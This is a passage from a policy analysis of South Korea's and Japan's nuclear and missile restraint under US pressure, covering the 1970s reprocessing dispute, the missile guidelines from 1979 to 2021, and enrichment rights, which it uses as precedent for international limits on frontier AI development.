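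The January poll followed a senior government official's remark to reporters that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons. Even among supporters of Takaichi's cabinet, 57.6% disagreed and 21.8% agreed.

Lu sees the proposed exception as the easiest first step towards a Japanese bomb. The exception could weaken a taboo, but it would immediately tie Japan more closely to American weapons. A government that no longer trusted the American guarantee would have more reason to reconsider the pledges against possession and production. So far, doubts about American protection have led Tokyo to ask for a more visible form of it. The exception is also easier to adopt than a weapons programme, because the cabinet can rewrite a strategy document without the cooperation of a utility or a governor.

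### Renouncing the weapon and keeping the means

Japan has renounced nuclear weapons but kept most of the means of making them. In exchange for its promise not to build them, it received American protection, access to nuclear fuel and technology, and eventually standing permission to separate plutonium. It also accepted inspectors in its plants, conditions on its use of American nuclear material, and a duty to account for its plutonium stock in great detail.

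The arrangement has lasted partly because neither side has to trust the other completely. Japan already has some of what it would need to build nuclear weapons if the US guarantee failed, which makes its promise not to build them easier to defend at home. The United States can accept the risk that Japan breaks that promise because designing and building weapons would take time, and inspectors would probably notice. Without that delay, allowing Japan to keep this capability would be far more dangerous.

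Japan's arrangement also depended heavily on trust in its intentions. Washington has not trusted every ally equally, which is why South Korea has spent decades asking for the same terms. If latency is possible in AI at all, a Japanese negotiator would have good reason to start from this precedent in AI talks and offer to forgo frontier training runs while keeping the chips, data centres and engineers.

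## How South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s

South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s and gave it up under pressure from the United States, its protector. Japan, as far as anyone knows, has not had such a programme since the Second World War, so South Korea's case is the better guide to what might happen if Washington asked an ally to forgo frontier AI and the ally refused.

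### Why Park wanted a bomb

In July 1969 President Nixon announced that Asian allies should take more responsibility for their own defence, a policy known as the Nixon Doctrine. The next year his administration decided to withdraw the 7th Infantry Division from South Korea, and by the end of 1971 about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there had left. Park Chung-hee, the general who had ruled South Korea since a coup in 1961, objected strongly. He had sent troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam, and he already thought Washington had been too cautious in two crises with North Korea. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) cites research by the historian Se Young Jang that identifies the withdrawal as a major catalyst for Park's decision to seek nuclear weapons.

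Washington offered $1.5 billion in grants, sales and arms transfers over five years to modernise the South Korean forces, as compensation for the troop withdrawal. The troops left on schedule, but Congress cut the 1973 request from $235 million to $150 million, and by that summer the programme was about $230 million behind, according to the OSD Historical Office's *Limited Retrenchment in East Asia*, a Pentagon history.

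The fall of South Vietnam in April 1975 added to Park's doubts about American protection. *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76* (Choi, 2014) shows from Park's speeches and diary that he blamed the American withdrawal for Saigon's fall. South Korea had also just found North Korean tunnels under the border. The United States kept about 600 nuclear weapons in South Korea at the time, and Park had little need for a few of his own as long as those stayed, but he doubted that they would.

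### The French plant

Park's secret programme was called Project 890. Choi dates it to early 1972, when Park ordered the official in charge of the arms industry to obtain nuclear weapons technology, but the CIA later concluded that Park authorised it in late 1974. The date is hard to settle because the South Korean archives hold very few documents on the project, according to the Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History*. Most of the evidence comes from American files and interviews given decades later.

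*South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) describes the plan's two stages. South Korea would first buy two types of reactor from Canada: CANDU power reactors, which can be refuelled while running, and a smaller NRX research reactor. Plutonium suited to weapons is easier to produce in either type than in the light-water reactors sold by American companies. South Korea would then buy reprocessing technology from the French company Saint-Gobain.

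South Korean officials told the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, that the small French plant would handle 20 kg a day, that inspectors would monitor it and that it would not produce weapons-grade plutonium. American officials calculated that it could produce 20 kg of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The assurance about weapons-grade plutonium did not satisfy them either because, as a State Department cable noted, ordinary reactor plutonium can also work in a bomb.

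### How Washington noticed

India's nuclear test in May 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and it led American officials to examine other countries buying reactors more closely. That July the US embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior South Korean defence planners wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons eventually. The embassy based this on little more than conversations with diplomats and a newspaper editorial.

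Better evidence came that autumn, once Seoul's attempts to buy nuclear technology had become visible. In November a report prepared for Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, described the talks with France and said Park had told Korean journalists that he had directed scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. A French diplomat then confirmed that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. In January 1975 American intelligence agencies concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years.

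US officials knew about the plant before construction began, largely because South Korea had to buy the key equipment from foreign governments that talked to the United States.

### Ratifying the NPT without giving up

Canada applied the first effective pressure. Its foreign minister wrote to Seoul in January 1975 that Canada would sell the CANDU reactor only if South Korea ratified the NPT, which it had signed in 1968. Park approved ratification on 7 March, and South Korea completed it in April.

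The United States had also been urging ratification, but *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime* (Jang, 2017) argues that American pressure was less decisive than people commonly assume. However, the South Korean government suspected that the United States had influenced Canada's decision, so American pressure is hard to separate from that decision.

Ratification did not end the programme. Officials in Seoul still hoped to buy the NRX research reactor, and the talks with France continued, according to the Wilson Center. Park may have thought he could prepare most of a weapon under the treaty and withdraw at the last moment. Ratification was still useful to Canada because it brought inspectors and made it much harder to divert plutonium secretly.

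### Fuel, credits and a French bill

In June 1975 the United States told Seoul that their existing nuclear agreement let Washington veto the reprocessing of spent fuel from American-supplied reactors. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, National Security Council staff members Lodal and Elliott privately called this a "tortured interpretation", but Seoul accepted it. Canada negotiated a similar veto for its own fuel, so the French plant would have had very little it could legally process.

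South Korea wanted a loan from the US Export-Import Bank for Kori-2, its second American reactor, and congressional committees had made clear that they would probably refuse unless Seoul gave up reprocessing. The State Department's *ROK Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing Plans* (1975), a draft instruction to the embassy, used this as its main argument. It also offered to study a reprocessing plant that several Asian countries might share, without promising that the plant would be in South Korea.

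France was less of an obstacle than Washington had feared. French officials said they would not object to a cancellation if someone reimbursed Saint-Gobain for the roughly $4 million it had spent. But Lodal and Elliott could find no good way to pay. Congress would see a direct payment as buying the French off, and taking the money out of military aid would anger the South Koreans, who were already unhappy about cuts. Even this small sum was politically awkward, which matters for AI proposals that rely on Washington compensating allies.

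### South Korea refuses

Sneider made the formal request in August 1975. The science minister expressed surprise and described the plant as a "learning tool". South Korean nuclear scientists offered the Americans unlimited access to it. Korean officials repeatedly pointed to Japan, which was buying a much larger plant from France and had not yet ratified the NPT, and asked why Washington was singling out Korea.

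The United States replied, in part, that Japan had made its plans years earlier and had a far bigger nuclear industry. Sneider also pointed out that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border between the two Koreas, and that the Soviet Union, China and North Korea would all react to a South Korean plant. The differences were real, but they were unlikely to console a government that felt the United States did not trust it.

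Sneider had wanted a "direct, early, and firm" approach in March, but he later wavered. By 4 September the deputy prime minister had warned him that pressing further would probably lead to a serious confrontation with Park, whom nobody had yet dared to brief. Sneider wrote in a now-declassified State Department cable that he was reluctant to force the issue and would prefer a compromise. He thought that South Korea had only a tentative interest in a weapons capability and that the United States would have other chances to stop it.

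On 23 October Seoul gave its answer: it could not cancel the contract "at this stage".

### The threat gets larger

The following month, two senior State Department officials set out three options for Kissinger in *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975): accept the plant with American inspectors inside, ask Park to postpone it, or press harder for cancellation. They recommended pressing harder by withdrawing the request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2 (about $1.5 billion in today's money), refusing permission to reprocess American fuel, and warning that future nuclear cooperation was at risk.

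Their proposal explicitly ruled out threats to the security relationship. Yet the attached talking points included a warning that a South Korea able to separate plutonium "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". Seoul probably saw less difference between this warning and a threat than Washington did.

Sneider preferred a delay of two or three years, with a hint that the United States understood South Korea's interest in an eventual weapons option. He also wanted to talk to Park about what would happen if American nuclear protection ended. His approach came closest to addressing Park's worry, but Habib and Lord rejected it because it seemed to condone a South Korean bomb. As a fallback, they would accept a five-year delay without the hint.

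Kissinger approved the tougher approach on 2 December. Sneider presented it to the prime minister on 8 December, and Habib then pressed Park's chief aide. When a South Korean vice minister asked what nuclear help the United States would give in return, Kissinger suspected a delaying tactic. The State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975) records his instructions to withhold the details until Seoul had agreed to cancel, and to see Park himself as soon as possible if it did not. Washington would consider a concession to save Park's face, but it wanted the commitment first.

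Within a month, on 14 January 1976, South Korea's deputy prime minister told Sneider that the government had come a "long way" towards reversing its position, and asked him not to rush it. By the end of the month Seoul had dropped the French plant. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

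South Korea got something in return for giving way. Canada sold it the CANDU power reactor, though not the research reactor, and Kori-2 went ahead. Choi adds that Washington offered more economic and military support, and argues that Park used the programme as a "trump card" to obtain it. That is plausible for the last few months, but less so for the earlier years, when South Korea was hiding the programme and so couldn't bargain with it.

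### Carter, Chun and the end of the programme

The French plant was only one part of the programme. In May 1976 US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review its whole relationship with the country if Seoul insisted on developing nuclear weapons, as Don Oberdorfer recounts in *The Two Koreas*. Park suspended the entire weapons programme that December. Some of the work continued, however, according to a 1978 CIA report discussed in *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*.

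President Carter then gave Park a new reason to want a bomb, which worked against American efforts to stop the programme. When Carter took office in January 1977, he planned to withdraw all American ground combat troops from South Korea, along with their nuclear weapons. Moon and Hayes, in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, treat the continuing nuclear work as partly a response to that plan. A study from the period, which the Nautilus Institute released as *Regional Rivalries and Nuclear Responses*, likewise put falling confidence in outside security guarantees first among the probable motives.

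The History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted* describes how Carter's own advisers resisted the troop withdrawal, as did Park, who lectured him at a summit in June 1979. New intelligence had also shown that North Korea's army was much larger than Washington had thought. Carter suspended the withdrawal that July, after only a few thousand troops had left.

In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot Park dead. Chun Doo-hwan, another general, seized power in a coup that December and badly needed American recognition. President Reagan received him at the White House in February 1981 and promised to keep American troops in South Korea. Chun ended what remained of the weapons work and dismissed hundreds of staff from the defence research agency. By then the United States hardly needed to threaten him, because it was offering the recognition and troops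 that a South Korean ruler most wanted.

### The 1992 declaration and the secret experiments

South Korea later accepted a stricter limit than the NPT required. In a joint declaration signed in January 1992, the two Koreas agreed not to make, possess, deploy or use nuclear weapons, and not to have enrichment or reprocessing facilities. President George H. W. Bush had just withdrawn the last American nuclear weapons from the peninsula. A declassified American paper in the National Security Archive had described a South Korean declaration of non-nuclear principles, drafted closely with Washington, as a possible result of talks between North and South.

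The declaration provided for mutual inspections, but the two sides never agreed on how to carry them out. North Korea later broke the declaration by reprocessing plutonium, enriching uranium and, in 2006, testing a bomb, while South Korea kept to it. If an AI agreement depended on China's restraint, Seoul would have good reason to agree on how inspections would work before it stopped any of its own AI development.

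In 2004, after accepting wider international inspections, South Korea disclosed two nuclear experiments that it had not reported to the IAEA. Its scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982 and enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%. The plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of what a first bomb would need, and the government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in breach of its obligations.

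The experiments show that a few curious or ambitious scientists can break a national promise on a small scale, and that inspectors may not find out for two decades, though this doesn't show that a weapons programme had survived.

### Why the pressure worked

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why sanctions often look less effective than they are. Countries that depend on the United States and expect it to punish them usually don't start a weapons programme, so the sanctions that outsiders can observe fall mostly on countries with less to lose. A dependent country that has already started a programme may still back down if it had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

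This fits South Korea well. Park started his programme before the United States regularly punished such efforts, and Habib and Lord thought his government expected Washington to give way eventually. Once it was clear that Washington would not, Park changed course within weeks.

Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), a study of West Germany, puts more weight on military protection. In his account, a protector can stop an ally's nuclear programme by threatening to abandon the ally while promising to stay if it complies. This works only if the ally depends on that protection so heavily that losing it would be worse than going without the bomb, and if it believes both the threat and the promise. Fear of abandonment is often what started the programme, so a clumsy threat may convince the ally that it was right to want the bomb.

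Alexander Lanoszka is more sceptical about threats of this kind. His *Atomic Assurance* (2018) argues that alliances are better at preventing nuclear programmes than at stopping them, and that an ally's economic and technological dependence does more to reverse a programme than threats to the ally's security.

The documents on the French plant mostly support Lanoszka, because American officials made specific threats about credits and fuel but were vague about the alliance. Rumsfeld's warning suggests that pressure through the alliance, as Gerzhoy describes, played a larger part in the suspension of the wider programme that December. South Korea's ambassador in Washington had already warned his government that the French contract put the whole relationship with the United States at risk. South Korea relied on the United States for both reactors and soldiers, so its leaders may have seen the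 risk to the alliance without an explicit American threat.

The other suppliers were just as important. Habib and Lord admitted that the United States had less leverage if South Korea could buy elsewhere, and French companies were discussing reactor sales with Seoul at the time. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) stresses that the dispute involved other suppliers as well as the two allies. If France had insisted on its contract, South Korea might have replaced some of what the United States threatened to withhold. Pakistan, which depended much less on Washington, also lost its French plant, but it built a bomb by enriching uranium with technology taken from Europe.

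Timing also helped. In January 1976 South Korea had a contract but no plant, so cancelling meant giving up a plan and a few million dollars. When the United States tried to restrain Japan the following year, the Tokai plant was already finished and ready to run, and the United States settled for a compromise.

### Did pressure only delay the programme?

The main objection to calling this a success dates from the start of the policy. In mid-1975 Lodal and Elliott were confident that Seoul could be persuaded to defer reprocessing, but they were pessimistic about the longer term because "the basic incentives" for a South Korean bomb would remain, and Seoul could find another supplier or build its own plant. They thought the underlying problem was Park's wish for a long-term nuclear guarantee, which the United States could not give.

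Later events partly support them. South Korea continued its work after both the cancellation and the suspension, and adjusted it in response to American troop plans. It is still asking for the right to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and polls regularly find that most South Koreans want the country to have nuclear weapons.

Delaying the programme mattered a great deal. Without a reprocessing plant, South Korea had no practical source of plutonium. The State Department estimated that even a five-year postponement would probably delay a South Korean weapon from the early to the mid-1980s. By then Park was dead, Carter's planned troop withdrawal had been cancelled, and South Korea's economy had far outgrown the North's. A government that restarted the programme would have had much more trade to lose and less reason to fear that the United States would abandon it.

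The reply seems stronger to me than the objection, but only because American troops stayed.

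## The limits on South Korean missiles, 1979 to 2021

While the United States was pressing Park Chung-hee to give up nuclear weapons, it also worried about the missiles that might carry them. It got Seoul to accept a limit on their range and payload instead of a complete ban. The two governments then loosened the limit four times before scrapping it in 2021. A limit on AI might well take the same form, with an ally accepting a numerical cap because it expects to be able to ask for a higher one later.

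### What Seoul got for accepting a limit

Park ordered work on a ballistic missile in December 1971, the year the 7th Infantry Division left. His engineers started from the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile that could also hit ground targets. American officials disagreed about how much to help. In the mid-1970s, when the US company Lockheed wanted to sell South Korea a solid rocket propellant plant, the deputy defence secretary urged approval, but a State Department memo advised against it.

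In September 1978 South Korea successfully tested the Baekgom missile, which could carry 500 kg for 180 km. A year later General John Wickham, the American commander in South Korea, wrote to recommend that the country stop developing ballistic missiles. Defence Minister Ro Jae-hyun replied with a promise not to exceed a range of 180 km or a payload of 500 kg. *한미 미사일지침 개정과 한국의 국방력 발전 방향* (2023), a report from the Seoul-based Asan Institute, notes that Ro's reply had no force in international law. But the two governments treated it as the start of their "missile guidelines". *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* (Kim, 2021) points out that the guidelines were still classified when they ended.

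NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview* instead reports that Seoul had accepted the same limits in 1972 in return for permission to copy the Nike Hercules. In both accounts, the limits let South Korea keep the missile it had just tested and ruled out only better ones.

In return, South Korea could buy American materials, parts and technology for its missiles as long as it kept to the limits, according to the Crisis Group's *The New South Korean Missile Guidelines and Future Prospects for Regional Stability* (2012). Washington could therefore enforce an informal promise by withholding parts, at least until South Korea could make them itself or buy them elsewhere. A range of 180 km was enough to hit Pyongyang, about 150 km from the border, but not the missile bases and weapons factories further north.

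Chun Doo-hwan cut the missile programme after Park's death, then revived it when North Korea tried to assassinate him in 1983. The Hyunmoo, an improved Baekgom, was in service by 1987. According to *Non-Proliferation Issues*, a System Planning Corporation paper for a US commission on missile threats, American inspectors found in 1990 that the missile complied with the 180 km limit but that South Korea could modify it to reach 250 km. A memorandum the same year confirmed the limits and extended them to scientific and commercial rockets.

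### Four revisions and an ending

The table shows the limits on ballistic missiles after each change. The payload is the weight allowed at the maximum range.

| Year | Maximum range | Payload | Increase in range | Other main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | – | – |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | 1.7 times | Liquid-fuel space rockets of any size |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg | 2.7 times | Drone payload up fivefold, to 2,500 kg |
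| 2017 | 800 km | No limit | None | – |
| 2020 | 800 km | No limit | None | Solid-fuel space rockets of any size |
| 2021 | No limit | No limit | – | All remaining limits end |

The permitted range rose in two jumps over 33 years to 4.4 times the original limit, an average increase of about 4.6% a year.

The first revision took the longest to negotiate. In the early 1990s North Korea began testing the Nodong, a missile with a range of at least 1,000 km, and Seoul asked for longer-range missiles. Talks began in 1995 and went through 20 rounds. The United States feared that a concession would undermine its negotiations with North Korea over missiles and plutonium. It demanded that Seoul allow US inspections of missile factories, provide information before each stage of development, do no research on missiles with a range above 300 km, and disclose civilian rocket work. The guidelines are secret,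 so it isn't clear how many of these demands the revision included.

President Kim Dae-jung asked Bill Clinton for 500 km in 1999, a year after North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan. He got 300 km. In return South Korea joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km. The regime limits what its members sell, not what they build for themselves, so South Korea had accepted for its own forces a limit that other members applied only to exports. A paper from South Korea's space agency later called the guidelines a humiliation, as Kim Bong-su reports in *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?*

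The 2012 revision followed North Korea's attacks on a South Korean warship and an island in 2010. President Lee Myung-bak wanted a range of 1,000 km. He failed to persuade Barack Obama in March 2012, but by October the two governments had agreed on 800 km, enough to reach all of North Korea from the southern city of Daegu. Lee's security adviser promised that South Korea would follow the export regime's rules and "maintain maximum transparency in missile development" (quoted in Asia Foundation 2012). The promise required fairly little new of Seoul, which had already joined the regime.

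In 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could reach the United States, and in September it carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test. Donald Trump and President Moon Jae-in agreed by telephone the next day to remove the payload limit. There is no sign that Seoul made a concession on missiles in return, although Trump gave provisional approval that week for South Korea to buy billions of dollars of American weapons. Keeping the 800 km range limit helped avoid another quarrel with China, which was still punishing South Korea for hosting an American missile defence system.

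The 2020 change was less tied to a particular crisis. South Korea wanted its own satellites to watch North Korea, and solid-fuel rockets were a cheaper way to launch small satellites. It also argued that Japan already had such a rocket. The talks took nine months.

By then the US government had indicated that it did not oppose ending the range limit too, so the termination in May 2021 was hardly a surprise. Joe Biden wanted to repair alliances and strengthen them against China. The White House's *U.S.-ROK Leaders' Joint Statement* (2021) says that South Korea was ending "its" guidelines after consulting the United States, and that the presidents "acknowledged the decision", so formally South Korea was withdrawing its own policy. The same statement mentioned peace in the Taiwan Strait, a subject Seoul had usually avoided, and South Korean companies pledged over $25 billion of investment in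 the United States around the summit. Either may have helped, but neither government described them as given in exchange for ending the guidelines.

### Exchanging payload for range

A missile flies further with a lighter warhead. Suppose a missile weighs 1 tonne without propellant or warhead, and carries 6 tonnes of propellant and a 2-tonne warhead. It weighs 9 tonnes at launch and 3 tonnes once the propellant is burned, a ratio of 3. A rocket's final speed is proportional to the natural logarithm of this ratio, and over these distances its range is roughly proportional to the square of its speed. If we ignore air resistance and some smaller effects, and assume the missile flies 800 km with the 2-tonne warhead, we get the following.

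| Warhead | Weight at launch ÷ weight after burning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tonnes | 9 ÷ 3 = 3 | 800 km |
| 1 tonne | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | about 1,270 km |
| 0.5 tonnes | 7.5 ÷ 1.5 = 5 | about 1,720 km |

A limit on range means little without a limit on payload, so the guidelines tied the two together. The 2001 version let South Korea build a missile with a range of 500 km if its payload was no more than 300 kg. The 2012 version allowed heavier warheads at shorter ranges. Asia Economy's *The First Ballistic Missile Secretly Developed by the U.S., 'Baekgom'* gives the terms as 1 tonne at 500 km and 2 tonnes at 300 km, while South Korean officials at the time cited 1 tonne at 550 km.

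Once the payload limit was gone, the range limit was very hard to verify. South Korea's next missile, the Hyunmoo-4, reportedly carries 2 tonnes for 800 km. The Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) estimates that it would exceed 1,000 km with half that payload. South Korea's compliance therefore depended on the heavy warhead it had declared, and an inspector who measured the missile could not have ruled out a lighter one.

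Flight tests are not conclusive either. In April 1999 South Korea fired a missile that came down only 40 km from the launch site, but American analysts believed it could fly far beyond 180 km. The details have never become public. That December, *US Officials Discuss South Korean Missile Plans* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999) noted press reports that Seoul had not kept Washington informed about a longer-range missile.

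### Space rockets and missiles

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead a long way if modified. The guidelines tried to separate the two uses by fuel. South Korea's liquid-fuel space rockets burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, which must stay extremely cold and is hard to store in a rocket for long. They would make poor weapons because an enemy might see the launch preparations and strike first. Solid propellant can be stored in the rocket ready to fire, so most modern missiles use it.

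From 2001, South Korea could therefore build civilian liquid-fuel rockets of any size, but each solid motor had to stay below a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1 million pound-seconds. At typical exhaust speeds, that is about 1.7 tonnes of propellant. The limit was sensible, but it affected civilian projects unrelated to missiles. The space agency says it was one reason the agency tried to keep its first lunar orbiter to 550 kg. The finished orbiter weighed 678 kg, and South Korea had to pay the American company SpaceX extra to launch it.

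### What South Korea built

South Korea had found ways around the range limit well before 2021. Cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft, faced looser rules, and by 2012 it had one that could fly 1,500 km with a limited payload. Drones were another way around the limit, because an operator can replace some of a drone's warhead with fuel to extend its range, as the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Long Bow* explains.

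South Korea also looked for help outside the United States. In the 1990s Russia repaid part of its debt to South Korea with weapons and technology. A South Korean businessman says he won a contract to scrap Russian intercontinental missiles and shipped parts, including two complete engines, to a warehouse of South Korea's intelligence service. The later Hyunmoo-2 missile looks very much like Russia's Iskander, though there is no conclusive proof that it is a copy.

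South Korea then used most of what each revision allowed. It tested a missile with a range of 800 km and a 500 kg warhead in June 2017, and the much heavier Hyunmoo-4 in 2020. It tested a solid-fuel space rocket in March 2022, although its first large spy satellites still launched on SpaceX rockets.

The Hyunmoo-5, which South Korea unveiled in October 2024, weighs about 36 tonnes and can carry a warhead of up to 8 tonnes, 16 times the original limit. It is designed to destroy deep bunkers without a nuclear weapon. With a much lighter warhead it might fly 3,000 km, far enough to reach most of China. War on the Rocks' *South Korea, Conventional Capabilities, and the Future of the Korean Peninsula* describes such heavy missiles as part of a strategy for threatening North Korea's leaders and nuclear forces independently of the United States. The end of the limits therefore gave Seoul some insurance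 against abandonment by the United States, and perhaps a partial substitute for nuclear weapons.

### Did the limit work?

There is a fairly strong case that the limits worked, even though they began as a promise in a minister's letter. No one has shown that South Korea deployed a ballistic missile that broke the limits in force at the time. It negotiated for six years to get 300 km, then waited another eleven for 800 km, and both times accepted less than it had asked for. None of the revisions followed an open breach.

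South Korea seems to have kept to the limit even after it gained the means to exceed it. By 2009 it was deploying a cruise missile with a range of 1,000 km and had Russian help with rockets, so it could probably have built a ballistic missile with a range well beyond 300 km. It held back for at least three more years, presumably because it valued the alliance and American technology more than the extra range. A sceptic could still say that the limit lasted only while Washington cared enough to object.

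The Crisis Group thought that by 2012 Seoul was ready to abandon all the restrictions and that the United States could not have stopped it. It added that once Seoul had decided on new guidelines, both allies had an interest in presenting a united position. American consent may therefore have been partly a way to keep some limit in place. After 2017, Washington saw stronger South Korean missiles as useful against North Korea and perhaps China, and the two governments removed the remaining limits in less than four years.

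I think the limit delayed South Korea's longer-range missiles for many years, and that it lasted because it was revised. A fixed limit of 180 km would probably have collapsed in the 1990s, when North Korea's missiles could already fly several times as far. But Seoul also learned from the regular revisions that a new threat was a good reason to ask for more, and the United States never found a limit that would end the requests.

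A ceiling on training compute would be harder to manage than the missile limits were. South Korea could build a more capable missile within the limits, but only as far as physics allowed, and a longer range normally needed American agreement. A fixed compute ceiling would allow more capable models as algorithms improved, without any negotiation. At the threefold yearly gain assumed in the MIRI draft treaty, it would loosen in 16 months by as much as the missile range limit did in 33 years. To hold ability steady, the parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling. South Korea's missile limits were only ever relaxed, so its record is little evidence of whether it would accept a limit that kept tightening.

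## South Korea's pursuit of enrichment, reprocessing and nuclear-powered submarines

South Korea has been free to build missiles of any size since 2021, but it still needs American permission to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Japan got that permission in advance in 1988. Both countries have renounced nuclear weapons, run large nuclear industries and rely on American protection, so South Korean officials have long asked why their country should have fewer rights. Lee Jae Myung's government wants the same treatment as Japan. It also wants fuel for nuclear-powered submarines, which Japan does not have.

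### What the agreements of 1974 and 2015 allow

The limits come mainly from South Korea's "123 agreement" with the United States. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires such an agreement before the United States can supply another country with reactors or nuclear fuel. The partner must accept international inspection. It must also get American consent before it enriches or reprocesses material that came from the United States or was produced with American technology, as Davenport (2025) explains in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*. In theory, South Korea could enrich other uranium in a plant of its own design without American consent. But it promised in its 1992 declaration with North Korea not to have enrichment plants, and building one would risk a serious dispute with the United States, its main ally.

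Washington used the 1974 agreement to claim a veto over reprocessing during the dispute about the French plant. The agreement was due to expire in March 2014. Talks on a successor began in October 2010 and took nearly five years, largely because Seoul wanted advance consent for both enrichment and reprocessing. According to *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (Orta, 2026), the chief American negotiator, Robert Einhorn, described the US position as "not now" rather than "no, never".

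The new agreement took effect in November 2015. The table compares it with Japan's.

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium to below 20% | Allowed | Only after talks in a joint commission and written US agreement |
| Reprocessing spent fuel | Advance consent for listed plants | Only with US agreement in each case |
| Industrial plants | One for enrichment; one for reprocessing, unfinished | None |
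| Military use of the material | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Duration | No fixed end; six months' notice | Until 2035, with a possible five-year extension |

Under its 2015 agreement with the United States, South Korea may send spent fuel abroad for reprocessing without asking for U.S. permission again, and the agreement introduced the possibility of enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. South Korea may also carry out the first step of pyroprocessing, a reprocessing method its scientists have worked on for years.

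In pyroprocessing, engineers turn spent fuel into metal, dissolve it in molten salt and pass an electric current through it. Most of the uranium collects on one electrode, and the plutonium comes out later, mixed with other heavy radioactive elements. Supporters say this mixture would make a very poor bomb, whereas ordinary reprocessing can produce pure plutonium. Critics reply that a state could purify the mixture with further chemistry, and that it would already have done the hardest part by removing the plutonium from the intensely radioactive fuel.

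The two governments began a ten-year joint study in 2011 to find out whether pyroprocessing was technically feasible, affordable and acceptably safe from misuse. In 2021 South Korea's science ministry reported that the results were largely inconclusive and that more research was needed. The joint commission met in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and then stopped meeting.

Washington was not solely to blame for the halt, which Nuclear Engineering International's *Korea presses US for expanded nuclear fuel rights* attributes partly to President Moon Jae-in's policy of phasing out nuclear power and partly to a dispute between American and Korean companies over reactor designs. Still, the 2015 agreement gave South Korea a procedure rather than a right, and it worked only if both sides wanted to meet. An ally that accepted a limit on AI in return for a promised review would want a date for the review and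 a default outcome in case the review never took place.

### Seoul's reasons and the objections to them

Fuel security is probably Seoul's best argument for enrichment. South Korea has 26 reactors, which provide nearly 30% of its electricity, and imports all its enriched uranium. Estimates of Russia's share range from just over 30% to 45%. The higher figure comes from import statistics that also list Canada and Australia, neither of which enriches uranium commercially, so it may misstate South Korea's dependence on Russian enrichment. Even the lower estimate is a large share to buy from a country that now has a military partnership with North Korea.

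The objection to enrichment is that a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the useful isotope. Most reactors need 3–5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. Enrichment gets easier as the concentration rises, so reaching 20% takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. The 20% ceiling in the 2015 agreement therefore provides less protection than it may appear to.

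If South Korea built an enrichment plant large enough to meet its own needs, it could rearrange 1% of the plant to make enough weapons-grade uranium for four or five bombs a year. The country's reactors that use enriched fuel would need about 2.6 million units of enrichment work a year, at a typical 110,000 units per gigawatt of capacity. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes around 5,500 units.

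South Korea could reply that inspectors would probably notice. It could also accept a foreign-run plant whose centrifuges were closed to Korean staff. Buying enriched uranium from a foreign supplier would be cheaper. The state nuclear company KHNP signed a ten-year contract with the American enrichment company Centrus in February 2025, and may invest in its Ohio plant. This would reduce South Korea's dependence on Russia but increase its dependence on the United States, so it would do more to secure supply than to provide autonomy. The US government also has a commercial reason to prefer this option, because it has put about $3 billion into domestic enrichment.

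The waste argument for reprocessing is weaker. South Korea had about 19,110 tonnes of spent fuel in 2024, and storage at Kori and Hanbit, two of its oldest nuclear power stations, will be full by the early 2030s. Supporters claim that reprocessing could reduce the volume of waste by up to 90%. But a Korean reprocessing plant is unlikely to open before that storage fills up, and the country would also need a new type of reactor to use much of the recovered material. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant has also faced long delays. Steel and concrete casks could hold the fuel for decades, and KHNP hopes to have a Korean cask design approved by 2027.

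Reprocessing also poses a greater proliferation risk than storage. Spent fuel from most reactors is roughly 1% plutonium, so even a small plant handling 100 tonnes a year would separate nearly a tonne of plutonium annually, enough for over 100 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Pyroprocessing would make that plutonium harder to use in weapons, but South Korea has spent ten years on a joint study without settling whether it would be hard enough.

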